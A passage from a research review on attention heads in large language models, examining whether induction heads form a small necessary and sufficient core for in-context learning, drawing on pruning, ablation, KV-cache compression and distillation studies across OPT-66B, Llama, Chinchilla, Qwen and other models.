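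Todd and colleagues scored the heads of GPT-J on 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. Scoring all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B the same way would take about 2 million runs of the model on short prompts. Scoring a sample of 92 induction heads and 92 other heads from the same layers would take about 83,000 runs. The prompts should include multiple-choice questions, because the ranking of function-vector heads depends on the prompt format.

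One could then compare induction heads with other heads in the same layers that have similar function-vector scores. If the induction heads still survived pruning more often, function vectors would not fully explain the overlap. If the difference disappeared, the overlap would give little reason to think that the model needs those heads for induction.

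## Evidence from other models with tens of billions of parameters

It is unclear whether anyone has pruned the heads of another model as large as OPT-66B since it came out in 2022 and scored the survivors for induction. The ablation study of InternLM2-20B and the function vector study of Llama 2 70B did not involve pruning. Three other studies pick out groups of heads in models with 70 or 72 billion parameters. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that follow abstract patterns. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, traced how a model picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RazorAttention*, compressed a model's memory of long prompts except in the heads that scored highest for induction.

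| | Model | Basis for choosing heads | Share of all heads | Role of prefix matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1 70B | Effect on abstract patterns | At most about 0.7% for each of three kinds | Compared with the chosen heads' scores |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla 70B | Direct effect on the answer letter | 0.6% | None in the selection |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen1.5-72B | Attention on repeated random tokens | 15% | Basis for choosing most of the heads |

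### Abstract patterns in Llama-3.1 70B

Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 70B two examples of a pattern made of arbitrary tokens, followed by an unfinished third. After "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", the model should continue "ks ixe" with "ks", because the pattern is A B A. If the pattern were A B B, the answer would be "ixe". The model got 95% of these right. Literal induction can't solve them, because the right answer never appears in the earlier examples.

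The researchers propose that three kinds of head act in sequence. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* mark each token with its role, A or B. In intermediate layers, symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next. In later layers, *retrieval heads* fetch the token with that role.

To find the symbolic induction heads, they paired an A B A prompt ending in "ks ixe" with an A B B prompt ending in "ixe ks". The right answer to both is "ks". They copied one head's output at the last position from the A B B prompt into the A B A prompt and measured how far the model moved toward "ixe", the answer that the other rule would give:

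score = (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks", after the swap) − (the same difference before the swap)

Suppose the logits of "ks" and "ixe" are 12 and 9 before the swap and 11.8 and 9.3 after it. The "ixe" logit minus the "ks" logit goes from −3 to −2.5, so the head scores 0.5. A head that only carried the token "ks" would score zero, because "ks" is the answer to both prompts.

The researchers set the cutoff so high that the chance of even one head in the model passing it by luck was less than 5%. None of the 13 models tested had more than about 35 heads of any one kind, which would be 0.7% of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1 70B. All three kinds appeared in every model that could do the task, including Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma-2 27B.

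Yang and colleagues also computed a prefix-matching score for every head in Llama-3.1 70B. Its correlation with the symbolic induction score was only 0.11. They conclude that the two kinds of induction use disjoint sets of heads, which overstates the result. If each kind consisted of 102 heads (2% of the total) and every head either belonged to a kind or didn't, a correlation of 0.11 would mean 13 shared heads, compared with 2 expected by chance. Fully disjoint groups would have a slightly negative correlation. Most of the heads would still be different, as Yin and Steinhardt also found for induction heads and function-vector heads in smaller models.

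The correlation between the symbolic induction score and the function-vector score was 0.86. (The figure of 0.82 in the previous section comes from an earlier version of the paper.) Yang and colleagues consider symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads to be essentially the same. But they computed both scores on A B A and A B B prompts, and both scores measure the effect of replacing a head's output at the last position, so they would agree to some extent anyway. Results on their other tasks also suggest that the heads specialize. On word analogies, the symbolic induction scores for antonyms and for synonyms had a correlation of −0.63.

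Symbolic induction heads may also be less like ordinary induction heads than their name suggests. The researchers used four-token patterns, such as A B C B, to check whether these heads match roles the way ordinary induction heads match tokens. The heads' keys and queries reflected a token's position within its example (correlations of 0.73 and 0.63) more than the role of the token before it (0.29 and 0.33). So these heads may find their target by its position in the example, without matching what came before it.

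The closest result to pruning for a newer model of this size is an ablation in this study. Disabling heads in order of their symbolic induction scores, highest first, quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of the model's heads to get the same effect. This fits the idea that a large model has many spare heads for any one task. They also had to disable almost all the heads when they chose them at random, which is surprising because removing half of all heads at random should remove about half of the important ones. The probability may have started to fall long before it reached zero.

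### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B

Lieberum and colleagues studied how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice questions, the format of most of the OPT-66B tasks. They took questions from six MMLU topics and gave the model no solved examples. Each prompt lists four options, from (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (", so the model has to supply a letter.

The researchers converted each component's output directly into logits, much as the copying test does for heads. A component's direct effect is the amount it adds to the correct letter's logit minus the average amount it adds to the logits of all four letters. If a head adds 0.9 to the correct letter's logit and 0.1 to each of the others, the average is 0.3 and the direct effect is 0.6.

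Forty-five components (32 of the model's 5,120 heads and 13 of its 80 feed-forward networks) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these components with their outputs on a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer.

These 32 heads are only the last step of the computation. One of them, in layer 24, moves information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt, where later heads use it to choose the letter. Other heads that work mainly through later components could have a small direct effect and go uncounted. The gradient score used for OPT-66B includes such indirect effects, so the 0.6% of heads counted in Chinchilla isn't comparable with the 30% that survived pruning in OPT-66B.

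Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads by where they attend in the questions. "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the correct option and copy it. "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four letters. "Single letter" heads attend mostly to one fixed letter. The remaining heads appear to amplify information that is already near the end of the prompt.

The researchers considered one route that resembles induction, in which an early head would attach each letter to the text of its option, and a later head would attend to the right text and copy the attached letter. They rejected this because the 32 heads attend to the letters themselves, which come before the option texts and so can't receive information from them.

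This doesn't rule out a role for ordinary induction heads. Every option's letter follows an opening bracket, and the prompt ends with one. If the model treats these brackets as the same token, an induction head should attend to all four letters. It couldn't pick out the right one, but it could make the model more likely to answer with one of the four. The measure of direct effect would miss this contribution, because a head that raises all four letters equally scores zero. Testing the heads on repeated random tokens would help show how many induction heads take part.

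The study's results are also a reason not to rely too much on small models. With five solved examples, Chinchilla 70B chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, which is about chance. The smaller model did somewhat better (32%) when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't use it to pick the right letter. Some of the heads that matter for this task in a 70-billion-parameter model may have no counterpart in a much smaller one.

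### Induction heads and the memory of long prompts

A model that generates text stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. With a long prompt, this store, called the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model's own weights. Tang and colleagues shrank it by letting most heads forget distant tokens:

1. They ran the model on a block of random tokens (2,500, for example) repeated four times.
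2. They selected the 14% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. They added the top 1% of *echo heads*, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it.
3. These heads kept their full cache. Every other head kept only the first four tokens and the most recent part of the text, which was either 4,000 tokens or a fifth of the text, whichever was longer.
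4. For each of those other heads, they averaged the keys and values of the dropped tokens into a single "compensation token".

With a long prompt, 15% of the heads keep their full cache and the other 85% keep a fifth of theirs, so the total cache shrinks to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 32% of its original size. In Qwen1.5-72B, the average score on 15 tasks with long texts fell only slightly, from 46.15 to 45.97. StreamingLLM, a method that keeps only the first and most recent tokens in every head, scored 22.29.

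Much of that gap may come from how many recent tokens each method kept. On one question-answering task, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 scored 18.9 with StreamingLLM but 40.8 when every head kept its last 4,000 tokens.

A control experiment on the same task is better evidence for the role of induction heads. The model scored 46.9 with a full cache. When the researchers protected the selected heads but used no compensation token, it scored 45.5, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. When they protected random heads, it scored 40.7, no better than with none protected. So a high induction score predicts which heads use distant text, at least in the smaller model. Tang and colleagues don't report this control for the 72-billion-parameter model.

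The 7-billion-parameter model also needed more heads than the usual definitions of an induction head would suggest. In a test of finding a fact hidden in a long text, it scored 69.5% when the researchers protected the top 5% of induction heads along with the echo heads. With the top 14%, it scored 86.6%, close to the 87.1% it reached with a full cache. Studies that count only the top 1% to 3% of heads would leave out many that help with this kind of retrieval.

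Echo heads also helped, and Tang and colleagues suggest that induction heads may depend on them. That dependence would fit the position-based form of induction in GPT-2, which relies on an echo head.

But *RazorAttention* doesn't remove any heads. The other 85% keep working on recent text, and Tang and colleagues think that these heads process what the protected heads retrieve. A typical few-shot prompt is much shorter than 4,000 tokens, so the method would leave every head's cache intact. The results show that heads with high induction scores matter for finding information far back in a text, but not whether they are enough for learning from examples.

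### Training length as a confound

Newer models may have fewer heads that can be removed without harm than OPT-66B does. Commonly cited figures for OPT-66B's training range from about 180 billion to 300 billion tokens, or roughly three to five per parameter. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 29 per parameter. Heads start with random weights, and in a short training run many of them may never learn anything useful. If that happened in OPT-66B, its tolerance for pruning is due more to how Meta trained it than to a general property of large models.

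Longer training could also change which heads survive. In the Pythia models, strong induction heads appeared early, while function-vector scores were still rising when training ended. A model with little training for its size might therefore depend more on induction heads than it would after longer training. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a similar delay in networks trained from scratch on abstract patterns. With a small vocabulary and few rules, the networks first solved the task with simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only after further training.

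Comparing OPT-66B with a Llama model can't isolate the effect of training length, because the models also differ in architecture and data. A better experiment would be to take snapshots of one model throughout its training, prune each to the same loss of accuracy, and score the remaining heads for induction. If fewer heads could be removed from later snapshots, short training would be a likely reason for OPT-66B's spare heads.

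Whether a head counts as redundant also depends on what researchers test. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), pruning seemingly redundant heads made three models reproduce 44% to 94% less memorized text, while performance on the language-modeling benchmark used to choose the heads held steady or improved. Different selection methods chose different sets of heads, but pruning them had the same overall effect. Heads that look useless on one benchmark may still store or retrieve training text, and longer training could give them more text to store.

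### Heads that share keys and values

In OPT-66B, each head has its own query, key and value weights, so researchers can delete one head without affecting the rest of its layer. Many newer models use *grouped-query attention*, where several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. Each group has four heads in Llama-3-8B and eight in Llama-3.1 70B. Researchers can still set a single head's output to zero, but to save the memory used by the shared keys and values, they have to remove the whole group.

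Pruning heads in groups can change which ones survive. For example, a hypothetical layer might have two groups of four heads, with importance scores of 9, 1, 1 and 1 in one group and 4, 4, 4 and 3 in the other. Pruning half of the heads one by one keeps those with scores of 9, 4, 4 and 4. Pruning the group with the lower total removes the most important head, because its group totals 12 and the other totals 15. Judging each group by its best head would keep that head, but it would also keep the three nearly useless heads in its group.

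When Tang and colleagues applied their method to Llama-3-8B, they kept the full cache for every group of heads that contained at least one induction or echo head. The average score fell from 35.44 to 34.86 on the 13 tasks that the model could do. But this rule can protect far more than 15% of the heads. If the qualifying heads were scattered at random, 48% of groups of four would contain at least one, and so would 73% of groups of eight.

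In a model with grouped-query attention, induction heads are probably not distributed at random. All the heads in a group share the same keys, so if one is an induction head, the keys already record the token before each position. The other heads would only have to learn a suitable query to match prefixes too, so induction heads may cluster in groups. A repeat of the OPT-66B comparison on such a model would therefore need a baseline that draws whole groups at random, because treating the heads as independent could make a chance overlap look significant.

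## Whether a small set of heads is enough

Premise 4 of the argument for a small core is that a small set of heads is enough for in-context learning. Even a strong overlap between induction heads and the heads that survive pruning couldn't establish that premise.

An irreducible core of heads would have to be necessary and sufficient for in-context learning, and contain no heads that the model could do without. Calling it *the* core also assumes that there is only one.

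### Four separate conditions

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a study of how GPT-2 completes syllogisms, gives working definitions of "necessary" and "sufficient" that rely on mean ablation. Write *M* for all the heads in a model and acc(*S*) for its accuracy when only the heads in the set *S* are working. The four conditions are then:

- Necessary: acc(*M* without *S*) is well below acc(*M*).
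- Sufficient: acc(*S*) is about the same as acc(*M*).
- Minimal: for every head *h* in *S*, acc(*S* without *h*) is well below acc(*S*).
- Unique: no other set is both sufficient and minimal.

A hypothetical model with four heads shows that a head can be enough for a task without being necessary. Heads A and B do the same job, and either one is enough. Heads C and D contribute nothing, so without A and B the model can only guess, which gives 50% accuracy.

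| Working heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 90% |
| B, C, D | 90% |
| A, C, D | 90% |
| C, D | 50% |
| A | 90% |
| B | 90% |

In this model, either head A or head B is enough for the task. A alone is sufficient and minimal, but it isn't necessary, because B can replace it. A and B together are sufficient, and they are necessary in that the model fails if it loses both, but they aren't minimal, because the model can lose either one. So the model has no irreducible core, meaning no set of heads that is sufficient, necessary and minimal.

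Pruning would seem to find a small core of heads even if there were none. Suppose that heads A and B have importance scores of 0.12 and 0.11 on one sample of prompts, and 0.11 and 0.12 on another. Removing heads one at a time, least important first, leaves A in the first case and B in the second. Each result looks like a core of one head, but the two results have no head in common.

Pruning could end in only one minimal set of heads if every head in a sufficient set were necessary by itself and extra heads never lowered accuracy. Any other sufficient set would then have to contain all of those heads. Real models don't meet these conditions, since some heads can compensate for the removal of others, and some heads lower accuracy.

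*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a trained model much like the invented one. Several heads in its second layer had learned induction. Ablating the strongest of them lowered accuracy by 1%, and ablating any other had almost no effect. The researchers then ablated every second-layer head except one. The strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and some of the others also did well. When they trained the model from scratch with a single second-layer head, each of the heads could learn the task, though more slowly.

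Some researchers use a looser test of minimality because of such backups. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), a head belongs in a circuit (a group of components that together perform a task) if it makes a considerable difference once certain other heads are removed. A and B would both pass, because each matters when the other is gone. A circuit that passes this test can therefore contain heads that the intact model could do without individually.

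*K-MSHC* (2025) instead builds redundancy into the definition, which is the smallest set in which *any* K heads can restore performance, while the heads outside the set achieve little by themselves. With K = 1, the only such set in the invented model is A and B together.

Induction is harder to fit into this definition because it needs heads with different jobs. Suppose a model needs a previous-token head P and either of two induction heads, A or B. With K = 2, P and A meet the definition because together they restore performance and B is useless without P. But P and B also meet it, so there are again two answers.

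The set of necessary heads also changes with the task. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), ablating one head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small reduced performance by 4.6% when the model continued sequences of numerals ("1, 2, 3"), but by 91.9% for number words ("one, two, three"). A small set of heads chosen for numerals might therefore leave out a head that is nearly essential for number words.

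### The size of the set left in OPT-66B

Pruning left about 1,382 heads in OPT-66B, about fifteen times the 92 in a top-2% set. Bansal and colleagues removed heads in large batches and in a fixed order, and they didn't test whether each remaining head was needed. Their result shows that these heads are roughly enough for the 14 tasks, but not that the set is minimal.

The set of heads isn't unique either. If ReCoRD and COPA share 71% of their top 30% of heads, each task's set contains about 400 heads that the other's doesn't.

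The "core nucleus" that Bansal and colleagues describe also includes most of the feed-forward networks. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of these networks deletes about 24 billion parameters. The pruned model still has about 42 billion, yet its few-shot accuracy was clearly lower. The experiment therefore neither demonstrates a small core nor rules one out.

Todd and colleagues built function vectors from the outputs of 100 heads in Llama 2 70B, but they added the vectors while all the other heads were still running, so their result doesn't show whether a small set of heads is enough.

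### Switching off everything else

Researchers can test sufficiency directly with a keep-only experiment, in which they switch off all but a few chosen heads and measure what the model can still do.

In an early test, Michel and colleagues kept a single head in one layer of a translation model or of BERT and left the other layers intact. For most layers, one head out of 12 or 16 was enough. But in the last layer of the translation model's encoder-decoder attention, which connects the translation to the source sentence, keeping only one head lowered the BLEU score by at least 13.5 points.

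These results don't show that a small set of heads is enough for the whole model. Keeping only one head in each layer of the translation model would remove about 94% of its heads, and its translations got much worse long before that many were removed.

*How to think step-by-step* (2024) compares groups of heads chosen for different subtasks of a multi-step reasoning problem. The group chosen for inductive reasoning also did well on the other subtasks, with the fewest active heads. This suggests that one group can serve several parts of a problem. But "inductive reasoning" is the name of a subtask here, and the researchers ranked heads by their importance for it, not by prefix matching.

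*Borrowed Geometry* ran a harsher test on a six-layer slice of Gemma 4 31B with 192 heads. It kept only the four heads it had identified as critical, 2.1% of the total, and set the other 188 to zero. It then measured the error per bit, which is 0.50 for guessing.

On three of the four tasks, removing only the four heads raised the error from 0.22–0.27 to 0.43–0.47. Keeping only those four gave an error of 0.50, the same as keeping four random heads or none. So the four heads were close to necessary for these three tasks, but far from sufficient. They were neither necessary nor sufficient for the fourth task, where the error was 0.05 with all the heads, 0.07 without the four and 0.48 with only the four.

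The method itself may cause some of this failure. Zeroing 188 heads at once gives the remaining ones inputs unlike any they received in training, so they might fail even if they could do the task with normal inputs. Retraining the model with only the remaining heads avoids this problem.

### Ten attention heads in a retrained model

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, did this for two small models. They kept a few attention heads and replaced the others with recurrent heads, which carry forward a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. A recurrent head uses less memory, but it is bad at recovering exact details from earlier text. The procedure has three steps:

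1. Ablate each head of the original model separately and measure the drop in accuracy on a synthetic task, in which the model must find the value listed next to a given key in the prompt.
2. Keep the heads with the largest drops and replace the rest with recurrent heads. Leave the feed-forward networks in place.
3. Train the new model to imitate the original.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads. The first two rows give the new model's average score as a percentage of the original's, and the other rows give accuracy in percent.

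| | No heads kept | 5 kept | 10 kept | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six knowledge tasks | 101.4 | 100.1 | 101.3 | 100 |
| Five retrieval-heavy tasks | 49.2 | 88.3 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Key-value lookup | 13.2 | 90.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| SWDE (information from web pages) | 27.7 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 25.1 | 30.0 | 34.4 | 33.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 39.2 | 40.3 | 42.1 | 46.0 |
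| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 50.7 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 60.1 |

The model recovered 95% of the original's average score on the retrieval-heavy tasks with 10 heads, 2% of the total. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered 96.4% with 10 of its 336 heads. These results are the best evidence for anything like premise 4.

But about 89% of the improvement from keeping 10 heads came from key-value lookup and SWDE, and Bick and colleagues had used key-value lookup to choose the heads. On MMLU and LAMBADA, the 10 heads recovered only 43% and 37% of what the model had lost.

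The researchers replaced the other 502 heads with recurrent ones, which still moved information between positions, and trained the whole model to work with them. So 10 attention heads can handle most exact retrieval when hundreds of recurrent heads do the rest of the work, but the original model might not manage with 10 heads if the others were removed without replacement.

It isn't clear how many of the 10 heads are induction heads. Bick and colleagues describe a *gather head* that, in a list with entries like "scallops:50", collects each entry's key and value at the line break after it. An *aggregate head* later attends to the line breaks and takes the value from the right one. As in induction, an earlier head prepares information that a later head uses to find a match. But an aggregate head attends to a line break rather than to the token after an earlier match, so it could have a low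 prefix-matching score. None of the five retrieval-heavy tasks specifically tests whether a model can infer a new rule from solved examples.

The six knowledge tasks (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, Winogrande, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA) are all among the 14 tasks used to prune OPT-66B. The converted Llama model matched the original Llama model on these tasks with no attention heads. If this also holds for much larger models, nearly half of the pruning tasks give little evidence about which heads a model needs to retrieve information from a prompt.

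### Training a model to copy less

Şahin and colleagues reduced the reward for copying during training, a method they call HAPAX, rather than removing heads from a finished model. Their one-billion-parameter HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the normal model at repeating random sequences, but did about as well on 34 abstractive tasks.

The losses were much larger on extractive tasks. Averaged over 28 of these tasks, accuracy with five examples was 51.3% for the normal model and 30.2% for the HAPAX model. Some of the largest differences were on simple tasks:

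| Task | Normal | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of three items | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Find a person's name in a text | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Choose the last of three items | 65.6% | 46.5% |
| Choose the color from a list with animals (three items) | 63.4% | 60.2% |

Of the 24 extractive tasks with a statistically significant difference, 23 favored the normal model. At 2.8 billion parameters, all 28 did, and the normal model averaged 49.2% against 30.8% for HAPAX. On abstractive tasks, the larger HAPAX model did slightly better than the normal one (25.2% against 23.0%). Strong copying therefore seems to matter a good deal for extractive few-shot tasks and little for abstractive ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single core of induction heads supports both.

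However, the HAPAX model did much worse on some abstractive tasks, which the average doesn't show. In the smaller pair of models, the normal model classified sentiment with 64.6% accuracy and the HAPAX model with 17.4%. The examples usually contain the right label, so copying can help even though the researchers count the task as abstractive. When they left out every example with the right label, the normal model's accuracy fell to 2.7%, while the HAPAX model's rose to 36.8%.

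Leaving the right answer out of the examples puts a model that copies at a disadvantage. If a task has only two labels, all five examples then show the wrong one. The HAPAX model's lead under this condition (22.1% to 15.1%) therefore probably exaggerates its advantage at abstractive tasks.

Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version, which ignored tokens that the model could predict by copying from *similar* words. This excluded 52.5% of the training data. Accuracy at repeating random sequences was 89% lower than in the normal model, and the abstractive average fell to 10.9%. The stricter model still named capital cities about as well as the normal one (29.1% against 29.6%). It might have learned more than copying from the excluded data, so its lower average doesn't show that abstractive tasks need induction.

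How the models were trained also affected how much they relied on a few heads, even though they had the same architecture and training text. Disabling the top two previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, but did less damage to the HAPAX model and less still to the stricter version.

Two methods that the researchers abandoned show how easily a model can replace its induction heads during training. In one, they penalized prefix-matching attention directly. The model learned to attend one position past the usual target, where it could still read the token it needed, so its prefix-matching scores fell but it kept copying. In the other, they trained a 160-million-parameter model and reset any head whose score rose above 0.3. This model developed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

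### Adding copying exercises at equal compute

Bansal and colleagues suggested that extra training objectives could increase the number and strength of induction heads, which might improve in-context learning. Sabry and Belz tested a similar idea by mixing copying exercises into the training text. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, half of the texts began with an exercise, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or used a mix of forward and reverse order.

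Models of the same size used the same amount of training computation, so the exercises replaced some natural text. The next table compares the model trained only on natural text with the best model trained on exercises, using the average few-shot score on 14 standard benchmarks.

| Parameters | Natural text only | Best with exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 22.7 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 billion | 23.6 | 23.9 |
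| 1 billion | 24.2 | 24.3 |

Sabry and Belz treat these differences as noise.

This test is weaker than it appears, because the exercises didn't clearly strengthen induction at every model size. The researchers took the top-scoring head in each layer and counted how many had a positive induction score. At the two smaller sizes, the selected exercise-trained models had slightly more such heads than the natural-text models (5 against 3, and 8 against 7). At 1 billion parameters, the exercise-trained model had 6 and the natural-text model had 12. The natural-text model also did better on 19 simple function tasks at this size, so that result is compatible with the idea that more induction helps.

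At 1 billion parameters, the exercises also raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) from 14.1 with natural text only to 14.9. Any benefit from stronger induction might have made up for poorer learning from natural text.

The ablations are more informative about sufficiency. Removing the top induction heads in every layer of the 1-billion-parameter model trained on natural text reduced its average score on the function tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. In the models trained with exercises, the drop was between 8.7% and 14.5%. Even in the worst case, the model still reached about four-fifths of its original score with the remaining heads.

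### What heads that look redundant can do

A set of heads can also be enough for the chosen tests but not for other things the model does. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, for example, the researchers left the model's weights unchanged and gave each head a gate that could switch it off. They tuned the gates to switch off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on a benchmark.

With gates tuned on Wikipedia articles, this method removed 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads. Perplexity on other articles from the same benchmark improved from 10.08 to 9.16, whereas removing 729 random heads raised perplexity to 146.82.

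The researchers then tested memorization. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given its first 16 tokens, reproduced the next 16 exactly (they also used 32 and 50). Memorized passages fell from 5,590 to 315, a drop of 94%, so the removed heads had contributed to memorization. This drop is the top of the 44% to 94% range mentioned in the previous section.

That doesn't mean they stored the passages. A single wrong token ends an exact reproduction. If pruning lowered the chance of getting each token right from 99.9% to 95%, the chance of getting 32 in a row would fall from 97% to 19%. General disturbance might therefore explain part of the loss. Random pruning reduced memorization by similar amounts, though it also badly damaged the models' ordinary predictions.

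Tuning 1,200 gates on one kind of text is a form of training on it, so the improvement in perplexity may mean that the pruned model became better at Wikipedia articles and worse at other things. Tuning the gates on LAMBADA instead identified only 558 heads in GPT-2 XL as redundant, and removing them lowered memorization at 16 tokens by 76%.

Bansal and colleagues chose which attention heads to remove from OPT-66B based on their effect on 14 tasks. The 3,226 removed heads could have had similar functions that none of those tasks measured.
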